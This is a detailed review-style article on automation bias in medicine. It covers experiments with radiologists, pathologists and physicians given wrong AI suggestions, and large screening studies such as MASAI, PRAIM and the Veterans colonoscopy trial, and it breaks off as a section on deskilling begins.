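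Professional pilots made the same errors. In a study published the year before, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots in a flight simulator a false warning of an engine fire while the other engine instruments showed normal readings. Every pilot who faced the warning shut the engine down, although the pilots had indicated beforehand that a warning message alone would not be enough. Many later remembered confirming signs that the simulator had not displayed. This suggests that some shut the engine down because they believed the instruments confirmed the fire, not as a precaution despite normal readings. However, the study had no comparison flights without automation, and shutting down a healthy engine may seem less risky than ignoring a fire.

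### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In the best-known medical experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers prepared a suggested category for each mammogram and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

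| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists chose the right category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. All three groups also rejected the suggestion in almost a fifth of cases when it was right, so they were not simply copying it.

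The size of the effect is less certain than it appears in the table, because the study compared right advice with wrong advice and never had the radiologists grade the mammograms without suggestions. If the inexperienced group would have graded 80% correctly unaided, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 60 percentage points. If they would have graded 60% correctly unaided, right advice raised their accuracy to 80% and wrong advice lowered it by about 40 points. Either would be a serious loss, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool needs to know how much of the gap comes from wrong advice.

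Dratsch and colleagues tested the effect of a tool proposing a wrong grade, and another experiment used eye tracking to test the effect of a tool missing a cancer. When the AI gave false-negative suggestions, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This fits better with readers relying on the tool for part of their search than with their studying each cancer as usual and then deferring to the tool.

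### Pathologists, with and without the tool

Two recent pathology experiments give better evidence about cause, because the same people also read the same images without AI. In both, the AI errors were real mistakes by working models rather than ones invented by the researchers.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The estimate matters because some genetic tests are unreliable if the sample contains too few tumour cells, and the researchers used 25% as the threshold. Each expert assessed 20 images unaided and, at least two weeks later, assessed them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown.

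With AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when there was one. But when experts switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold that matters for testing, they introduced an error more often than they corrected one. They switched in 67 of the 560 assisted readings, correcting an error in 29 and introducing one in 38.

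The 38 readings are the 7% mentioned at the start. Rosbach and colleagues note that an older review of other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. The 7% is a share of all assisted readings, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the chance of being misled by a wrong estimate is higher. But nobody repeated the task without AI, and experts who estimate by eye will sometimes land on the other side of a threshold when they repeat the estimate two weeks later. Some of the 38 errors, and some of the 29 corrections, would probably have happened without the tool.

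Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, as there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without. But the errors were larger with the countdown, missing the true percentage by an average of 28 points, compared with 19 points without it. Across all the readings, the experts also moved further towards the AI's estimate under time pressure. This fits the idea that people rely on a tool more when checking is harder, although 19 readings in each condition are too few to be sure about the size of the errors. Experts with more experience relied on the AI less.

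In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists graded 115 biopsy slides from the larynx, with and without a model's prediction. On average, the model helped them detect invasive cancer. The published sensitivities imply that they missed it in 54 of 312 readings without the model and in 35 with it.

The model missed the cancer on six slides. Eight pathologists read each of these slides with the model's help, and they missed the cancer in 19 of the 48 readings (40%). The same pathologist had found the cancer when working alone in only five of those 19 cases. In the other 14, the pathologist had missed it then too, because the slides were difficult for everyone. Some had been cut at an awkward angle, and one showed cancer beneath a normal-looking surface. Without the unaided readings, all 19 misses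 might have been blamed on the model.

Those five missed cancers still matter, and the model had labelled all six wrong predictions as low-confidence. The pathologists with less experience in this field accepted some predictions that were badly wrong, such as normal tissue or a mild abnormality. Two specialists also missed cancers but diagnosed a severe abnormality, which is a less dangerous mistake. When the model made the opposite error and classified three severe abnormalities as cancer, the pathologists corrected it each time. It may be easier to reject something a tool has wrongly detected than to find something it has missed.

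### Less training, more over-reliance

The gap between novices and specialists was much wider among 20 radiology residents in Turkey. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave each resident 15 written descriptions of invented breast-imaging cases. Each came with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either consistent with the experts' opinion or off by at least 33 percentage points. A language model had helped to write the cases and the estimates, but the residents saw each estimate as a percentage with a short interpretation, much as a narrow tool might present it.

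The residents assigned a BI-RADS category and recommended what to do next, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening.

| Correct answers | Right estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| BI-RADS category, all residents | 72.7% | 62.0% |
| Next step, all residents | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| Next step, early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Next step, advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Wrong AI estimates affected the residents' choice of next step more than the category they assigned, and the fall in category accuracy was not statistically significant. This is possibly because the category depends mostly on the described findings, whereas the decision to biopsy also depends on how likely cancer is, which the AI had just estimated. A study that recorded only the residents' grading would have missed much of the potential harm. In cases of cancer where the AI estimate was falsely reassuring,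 early-stage residents chose the right next step 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the estimate was right.

The advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, were barely affected. They also noticed the errors, giving a median score of 1 out of 5 for their confidence in the wrong estimates, compared with 3 among the junior residents. The score of 3 suggests that the junior residents had doubts but lacked the knowledge to act on them. As in Dratsch's experiment, though, nobody worked without AI, so the 32-point gap among the junior residents combines the help from right estimates with the harm from wrong ones.

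*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, reports a study in which 21 clinicians each assessed two cases with a narrow AI tool for diagnosing autism and two without it. When the tool was wrong, trainees made the correct decision 0% of the time, against 67% for fully trained clinicians. This comparison could easily mislead, because the published percentages imply that it rests on only ten decisions, four of them by trainees. Overall, clinicians were right in 57% of cases with the tool and 67% without it, a difference well within the range of chance.

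In the larger studies, training and experience gave some protection against wrong advice. This is compatible with the chest X-ray experiment, in which experience did not predict who benefited from AI, because that result concerned the average effect of a tool that was right most of the time. An experienced reader can be better at rejecting the tool's errors and still gain no more from it overall, if she needs its correct answers less.

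### Failing to learn from outcomes

Professionals could correct their trust in a tool by seeing what happens to patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether they do. In two online experiments, 223 physicians each saw a series of 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

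The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers treated the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct answer.

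| | Drug works equally for all | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effect, "highly sensitive" | 70 | 68 |
| Rated effect, "low sensitivity" | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians made the labels harder to disprove by following them. In the second experiment, a typical physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and about 16 of those recovered. She left only about seven untreated, and about five of them recovered. The rates are the same, but 16 recoveries after treatment are more striking than five without it. To discover that the drug was useless, she would have had to withhold it from more of the patients for whom the AI recommended it.

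The ratings of about 70 for the "highly sensitive" patients are also close to the share of treated patients who recovered. The physicians may have been reporting that share and ignoring the untreated patients. This would explain why they rated a useless drug almost as highly as an effective one, but not why they gave lower ratings for the other group, which recovered just as often when treated.

In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With numbers that small, chance will often produce a gap of 10 or 15 points between two recovery rates, so even a careful physician could not have ruled out that the labels were slightly informative. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to a classification may be sensible when the disease is unfamiliar and nothing else is known. They argue that the ratings should still have followed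 the evidence more closely. That is hard to dispute in the second experiment, because if 70% of patients recover untreated, a drug can raise the recovery rate by at most 30 points.

The experiments had no group without labels and no group whose labels came from a human specialist. They therefore show that physicians did not unlearn a wrong classification, but not whether it mattered that the classification came from an AI. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitude to AI nor how reliable they thought the system was predicted how far they followed the labels.

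Feedback in practice is usually worse than this. If a radiologist wrongly accepts a tool's all-clear, the missed cancer may not appear for a year or more, and by then another doctor may be treating the woman. Feedback on false alarms comes sooner, because biopsy results arrive within days. A professional who learns from experience may therefore become more sceptical of the tool's alarms but keep trusting its all-clears.

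### Language models are a different kind of tool

Two further studies tested chatbots and similar systems instead of narrow tools. Both involved open-ended diagnosis, in which neither the doctor nor the machine chooses from a fixed list of answers.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. The physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The control group received unaltered recommendations, while the other group received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

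Physicians who received the erroneous recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower than a control group that received ordinary ChatGPT advice. They were free to ignore the advice and had learned that such advice can be wrong, so the result suggests that general training alone is not a reliable safeguard. The trial shows that bad advice leads to worse diagnoses than good advice, but it cannot show how either group would have done with no advice.

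*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) had thirteen Spanish family doctors speak to 260 simulated patients with conditions that are hard to diagnose. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, a system built on GPT-4o listened in and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, the system ran out of the doctor's sight, so the doctor worked without its help.

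In 51 of the assisted consultations the system's leading suggestion was wrong, and in 29 of these (57%) the doctor's first diagnosis matched it. This is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it may seem, because doctors often made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion. The hidden suggestion was wrong in 47 of the unassisted consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 19 of those (40%). The system's only input was the conversation the doctor led, so if she failed to ask about a crucial symptom, the system lacked that information too.

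After adjustment, matching errors were 17 points more common with the system, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the plausible range ran from 3 points fewer to 37 points more. The study is too small to establish over-reliance or to rule out a large amount of it. In the same consultations, doctors included the correct diagnosis in a list of up to three 62% of the time without the system and 75% with it, also after adjustment. The benefit came mainly from the harder cases. In the easiest quarter, doctors did slightly worse with the system, though this analysis was exploratory. One of the three authors is affiliated with the company that makes the system.

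### Is it the machine, or the wrong advice?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. A referral letter with the wrong diagnosis or a senior colleague's mistaken remark can do the same. If so, an experiment that compares right and wrong AI advice shows the effect of wrong advice, and calling that effect automation bias adds a claim about machines that the experiment did not test.

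The objection applies to most of the medical studies described here. To answer it, researchers would need to give doctors the same wrong advice on the same cases, randomly telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a colleague. A third group would work without advice. Suppose the unadvised doctors get 80% of the cases right, those with a colleague's wrong advice get 60%, and those with the AI's get 55%. The wrong advice itself would then account for 20 of the 25 points lost, and the belief that it came from an AI would account for the other 5.

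*Do as AI say*, a 2021 study, used part of this design. It gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the physicians' diagnoses less accurate regardless of the label, although the radiologists among them rated the advice as poorer when they believed an AI had produced it. This supports the objection, at least for written advice on a single case. It also shows that general distrust of AI does not protect doctors from wrong advice, since they can think poorly of the advice and still follow it.

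But each physician saw only eight cases, which is too few for trust to build. Parasuraman and colleagues studied the complacency that develops when someone supervises a reliable system for a long time while doing other tasks. That complacency would need to be compared with how people treat a human assistant who makes the same mistakes at the same rate over weeks of work. People may well check a dependable colleague as little as they check a dependable system. In breast screening, for example, a second radiologist who knows the first one's opinion might look less carefully.

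For a hospital choosing between a tool and no tool, the comparison group without advice matters more than the group with a human adviser. The radiologist misses the same cancers whether they trusted the software because it was software or because it offered advice. The source of the advice matters when the tool would replace a colleague, as in double reading. It also matters when choosing a remedy, because teaching people about the weaknesses of AI will do little if they stop searching once anyone has offered an answer.

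Even if doctors respond to advice from tools and colleagues in the same way, a tool with a blind spot gives the same wrong answer to every professional who uses it, while a mistaken colleague misleads only the people who ask her. A hospital that uses such a tool therefore cannot count on different readers receiving advice with different errors.

### What the experiments cannot tell

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, classes the evidence that reliance on AI harms diagnosis as a "signal" because it comes from single studies or studies with design limitations. The evidence that AI improves detection in screening is stronger and includes large randomised trials. But those trials measure the net result, and a tool can find more cancers overall while causing professionals to miss some they would have found without it.

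The experiments also make errors far more common than they would be in practice. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the main cases in Dratsch's study, in half of those in the residents' study, and in half of the vignettes in Qazi's treatment group. In the earlier mammogram example, a radiologist would meet one missed cancer in about 1,575 unflagged examinations. Frequent errors should make participants more careful, and the studies of rare targets suggest that people would catch a smaller share of rare errors. If so, the experiments underestimate how often professionals accept an error when one occurs, and multiplying the laboratory acceptance rate by a tool's real error rate would underestimate the harm. The experiments still exaggerate the total number of errors accepted, because they include so many.

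Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. A researcher who shifts a cancer risk by 40 points may make an error that an experienced resident spots at once. Real models tend to fail on difficult cases, such as the badly cut biopsies, where the professional is also likely to fail. This is a reason to give the pathology studies more weight, even though they are small.

No patients were at risk in any of these tests. A radiologist might look more carefully if a woman's life depended on it, or less carefully with 80 more examinations waiting and nobody recording the answers. Participants also had more reason to follow the advice than they normally would, because they lacked much of the information they would normally use. The residents had no images, and the physicians in Vinas's study knew nothing about their patients except the label.

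Finally, the experiments were short. Dratsch's radiologists read 50 mammograms and the larynx pathologists read 115 slides with the model, which a busy department might get through in a day or two. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed the possibility that people's behaviour changes with repeated use. They propose measuring a *habituation effect*, which is the difference in results on the same day between someone who has had the tool all along and someone seeing it for the first time. The effect could be negative if people become complacent, or positive if they learn where the tool tends to fail. To estimate it, a trial would have to give professionals the tool at different times, with some waiting months.

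## What happens when tools enter routine clinical work?

In the United States, radiologists were using cancer-marking software on most mammograms before large studies had shown whether it helped. The FDA approved this software, called *computer-aided detection* (CAD), in 1998. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, was paying for it by 2002, and radiologists used it on 74% of mammograms in 2008.

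In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published the first large study of how computer-aided detection (CAD) software affects mammography in ordinary practice. After seven clinics installed the software, their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and their biopsy rate rose by almost 20%, according to Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography*. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could have been due to chance. Only about 5.5 in every 1,000 mammograms came from a woman with cancer, so even if the gain was real, the software would have caught one extra cancer per 5,000 mammograms and caused about 150 extra false alarms.

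The early software marked far too many cases that had no cancer. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a 2003 test with 19 radiologists, it marked 82% of them. The radiologists identified the cancer in 42% of readings with the software and 32% without it, but with the software they also recalled 24% of healthy women instead of 17%.

A much larger study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman, Buist and colleagues, 2015), examined 625,625 mammograms, about four-fifths of them read with the software, and found that it improved neither sensitivity nor specificity. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography* reports that the only difference in detection was that radiologists using the software found more *in situ* cancers,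 which are still confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous. Fenton responded with a commentary titled *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*.

Newer tools based on deep learning are more accurate, but after the older software failed, good results on stored images were no longer enough evidence. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe this failure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* and argue that only randomised trials can show whether AI improves screening. Their paper was the first report from such a trial.

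### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) took place within Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading.

In the AI group, a tool called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were supposed to read the images before switching on the tool's marks around suspicious areas. These marks were available only for scores of 8 to 10. The tool also flagged the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the flag was an obvious false alarm. In both groups, radiologists could refer difficult cases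 to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

The main test of safety was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years if no further round is due. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the screening results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) added the interval cancer results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

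| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
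| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but estimated it at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work for the first 80,000 women.

MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, meaning it set out to show that the new method was not much worse than the old one. The researchers decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Because the upper limit is below 20%, AI-supported screening narrowly met the trial's standard.

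The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* announced a 12% reduction, but this estimate rests on a difference of 11 women, and chance alone would typically move that difference by about 13 in either direction. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* rightly calls the reduction nonsignificant. A service short of radiologists may not need that reduction, because similar results with 44% fewer readings are already valuable.

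The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is easy to misread because sensitivity rises whether or not the extra cancers found would ever have caused harm. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next round. Some would have been larger by then, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them was *overdiagnosis*.

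The types of cancer found suggest that much of the extra detection was useful. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Detection of the lowest-grade in situ cancers did not increase. Later screening rounds should show more clearly whether the extra detection was useful, because women whose cancers were found early should have fewer left to find.

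### Germany's PRAIM study

Radiologists in Germany's PRAIM study chose for themselves when to use the AI tool, whereas in MASAI the protocol determined this. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every examination, and if either found it suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman.

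For each examination, a radiologist could open the images in the usual software or in a viewer made by Vara, which supplied the AI. Vara's software tagged 57% of all examinations as normal in the worklist because it rated them clearly unsuspicious. It also had a *safety net* for the most suspicious 1.5%, which the radiologist first read without any marks. If she judged one normal, an alert highlighted the suspicious area and prompted her to accept or reject the suggestion.

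The safety net appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, which may be slightly too strong because a second radiologist also read each examination and might have caught some of them.

The AI group consisted of examinations in which at least one of the two radiologists used Vara's viewer. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in this group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

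The adjustment was necessary because radiologists could see the "normal" tags before choosing which viewer to open. Some read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for studying suspicious images. This left the control group with more of the difficult examinations. The researchers adjusted for the tag and for which radiologists read each examination, and gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group.

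| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Radiologists found more cancers in the AI group with or without the adjustment, but the conclusion that the tool did not increase recalls depends entirely on the adjustment. Eisemann and colleagues ran several checks and found no sign of remaining bias, though an adjustment can't fully replace random assignment. Some bias could remain if radiologists also switched viewers for reasons the tag does not capture, such as noticing something odd in an image. Some of the researchers also work for Vara.

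Most of the extra cancers in PRAIM were in situ. These rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. This pattern is close to the early software's record, and it makes overdiagnosis a more serious concern in PRAIM than in MASAI, where invasive cancers clearly increased.

### Colonoscopy at the Veterans Health Administration

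The usual measure of quality in colonoscopy is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of procedures in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Adenomas are polyps that can turn into cancer, and patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop or die from bowel cancer afterwards. Randomised trials found that AI raises the rate, but studies of routine practice mostly found no benefit.

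The US Veterans Health Administration could run a better test because its budget was limited. In late 2022 it bought more than 100 GI Genius devices, which mark polyps during colonoscopy. There were too few for every hospital, so it chose the recipients at random, according to MedPath's registry entry for the study. Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, compared 42 sites that received the devices with 97 that did not, using 334,200 colonoscopies from before and after the devices arrived.

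| Adenoma detection rate | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with the device | 50.7% | 54.9% | +4.2 points |
| Control sites | 51.8% | 51.1% | −0.7 points |

The gain relative to the control sites was therefore about 5 percentage points. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 22% higher with the device available. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* calls this a "22% higher likelihood", which overstates the effect. When something happens about half the time, a 22% increase in its odds raises its probability by only about a tenth, from 50% to about 55%.

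The control sites make this study far more convincing than a comparison over time, such as the analysis of more than 3 million colonoscopies described in HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC*. That analysis found higher detection and fewer later cancers in 2022–2025 than in 2015–2019, but training, equipment and the mix of patients could all have changed too.

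The device did not improve the detection of sessile serrated lesions, a flatter kind of polyp that can also become cancerous. It also did not lengthen the examination or lead endoscopists to remove more harmless tissue. The researchers did not know which procedures endoscopists had switched it on for, so the study measured the effect of having it available. In a survey of 124 endoscopists, about three-quarters said they used it in more than 80% of screening and follow-up colonoscopies. If so, the effect of using it may be somewhat larger.

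The device's gain was similar for endoscopists at every level, including those who had already found adenomas in more than 65% of patients. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that he had expected it to help weaker endoscopists most. The similar gain across levels conflicts with *Evaluation of computer aided detection during colonoscopy among Veterans*, a small randomised trial by Wei, Chen and colleagues in which four highly skilled endoscopists found adenomas in 85 of 124 patients (69%) with a device and 96 of 120 (80%) without it.

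Much of that difference comes from one of the four, whose rate was 53% with the device and 74% without it. The published table gives a p-value below 0.0001 for this gap, but with only 71 patients it should be about 0.06. The trial is a reason not to promise every expert an improvement. The Veterans study is hundreds of times larger and is better evidence about experts in general. After seeing its results, the Veterans Health Administration decided to buy devices for all its facilities.

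### Why do these results look better than the experiments?

Wrong advice misled even very experienced radiologists in the laboratory, but radiologists in the MASAI trial found more cancers with a fallible tool, without recalling more healthy women. Both findings can be true because a tool's effect depends on how often it is wrong as well as on how people respond to its errors.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a radiologist working alone finds 80% of the cancers a tool would flag and 50% of the harder ones it would miss. With the tool, she finds 90% of the flagged cancers but only 20% of the others, because she has stopped searching carefully where nothing is flagged. Her habits with the tool are the same for both groups of cancers.

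| Cancers found, out of 100 | Routine work: tool flags 90 and misses 10 | Experiment: tool flags 50 and misses 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 72 + 5 = 77 | 40 + 25 = 65 |
| Radiologist with tool | 81 + 2 = 83 | 45 + 10 = 55 |

The tool helps in routine work but does harm in the experiment. Given the radiologist's habits, it is beneficial as long as it flags more than three-quarters of the cancers. But in the first column, over-reliance on the tool leads her to miss three cancers that she would have found alone. A trial that reports only the totals would show six more cancers found, but not these three misses.

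In practice, over-reliance may do less harm than this, because radiologists often miss the same cancers as the tool. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, tested the version of Transpara used in MASAI on stored mammograms. The tool gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening but only 45% of those that appeared later as interval cancers. By definition, the radiologists had not found the interval cancers either, and some may not have been visible. If a radiologist trusts a low score on such an examination, the result is usually no worse than it would have been without the tool.

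*The role of the tool.* MASAI removed the second reader from examinations where cancer was rare. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, six cancers were detected in the 30,464 examinations scored 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000. Examinations scored 10 still had two readers, and they made up 7% of the total but contained 85% of the detected cancers. The role mattered for the early software too. It did not help when US clinics added it to their usual reading, but the randomised trial *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* concluded that one reader using it could be an alternative to two readers.

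The laboratory experiments usually recorded one person's answer as final, but in routine work other people's judgement can also affect the outcome. In PRAIM, two radiologists read every examination, and in 59% of the AI group only one of them used Vara's viewer, so the other did not see the AI's results. When a radiologist wrongly accepted an alert, the consensus conference could still reject it. Of the 873 accepted alerts that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis, 536 ended without a recall. However, consensus conferences mostly protect against false alarms, because a cancer that every reader misses is never referred to one.

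Radiologists in MASAI also rejected many of the tool's strongest warnings. They recalled only 39% of the women in the extra-high-risk group, although they had been told to recall these women unless the flag was obviously wrong. The radiologists were mostly experienced readers and, unlike most participants in the experiments, could consult a colleague.

MASAI's designers hoped the scores would influence the radiologists. They expected a low score to make a radiologist less inclined to recall a healthy woman, and a high score to make her search harder. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias". They contrast MASAI's 29% increase in cancers found with increases of only 4% to 5% in a Swedish and a Hungarian study that added AI to a single reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists in the Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did not see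 the AI's results while reading. Seeing the scores may therefore have helped in MASAI, but the studies also used different software, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The tool has an even easier role in colonoscopy, where a wrong suggestion does less harm because it is quick to check. If a box appears around a fold of healthy bowel, the endoscopist can look at it more closely and move on within seconds. Half of those surveyed thought the device gave too many false alerts, yet it did not lengthen the examination.

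### How often did readers wrongly follow the tool?

None of these studies measured this properly. That would require knowing what the professional would have decided about the same patient without the tool.

In MASAI, radiologists saw the risk score before they looked at the images, so there is no unaided judgement to compare with their decision. Lång and colleagues infer that the scores and marks caused no harmful automation bias, because the false-positive rate did not rise. That is reasonable evidence about false alarms but weak evidence about missed cancers. If a radiologist overlooks a tumour because the tool gave it a score of 3, her decision counts as a correct all-clear until the woman's cancer is diagnosed. The cancer is then counted among the 82 interval cancers, along with tumours that no reader could have seen. We can't tell from this total how many such errors there were, only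 that they did not outweigh the benefits by much.

PRAIM comes closer, because the safety net appeared only after radiologists had made their own judgement. In 873 examinations, radiologists changed their minds but no cancer diagnosis followed, and 337 of these women were recalled when they might otherwise not have been. Radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts and may have missed some cancers by doing so. Eisemann and colleagues plan to investigate this after two to three years of follow-up.

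The "normal" tags are more worrying because radiologists saw them before reading the examinations. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. But the tagged examinations may have been easier to read, and the study could not measure reading times in the control group.

However, Vara's software also scored the control group's examinations, which allows a rough check on whether the normal tag led radiologists to overlook cancers. Among examinations the software classed as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 (13 per 100,000) in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 (23 per 100,000) in the control group. If the tag caused the whole difference, radiologists missed about 16 cancers because of it, far fewer than the 204 diagnosed after safety-net alerts.

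But the difference is borderline statistically significant, and the choice of viewer could also explain it. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a tagged examination may have preferred to study it in her usual software, which would have put any cancer in the control group. In both groups, radiologists sent about 5% of the tagged examinations to a consensus conference, so those using Vara's viewer were not simply accepting the tag.

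The Veterans study provides even less evidence about over-reliance. It has no record of polyps that both the device and the endoscopist missed, and the researchers did not know whether the endoscopist had noticed each detected polyp before the device marked it. A quarter of the surveyed endoscopists worried about relying on the device too much. Dominitz wonders whether it might weaken endoscopists' ability to find polyps without it.

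A screening service could measure the problem by hiding the tool's output on a random sample of examinations. It could then compare the cancers radiologists missed with and without the output, separately for low and high scores. The sample would have to be very large, because cancer is rare among the examinations a tool classifies as normal. In PRAIM, radiologists found only 45 cancers in 262,055 such examinations.

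## Does working with a tool erode the skill needed to check it?

Working with a tool may erode the skill needed to check it, but the main evidence for this is a before-and-after study of 19 endoscopists, and two other studies found no decline. Checking a polyp detector largely means finding the polyps it missed, and an endoscopist who can no longer find polyps unaided cannot do that.

While a tool works well, a loss of skill in its user barely affects the results. Suppose, using invented figures, that a device marks 90 of every 100 polyps, and the endoscopist confirms all of these and finds half of the other ten herself. Together they find 95. If her skill fades and she finds only four of the ten, they find 94, and nobody is likely to notice. Then a software update leaves the device marking only 60. She now finds 16 of the other 40, where she would once have found 20, so her loss of skill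 means four more missed polyps instead of one.

### The Polish study

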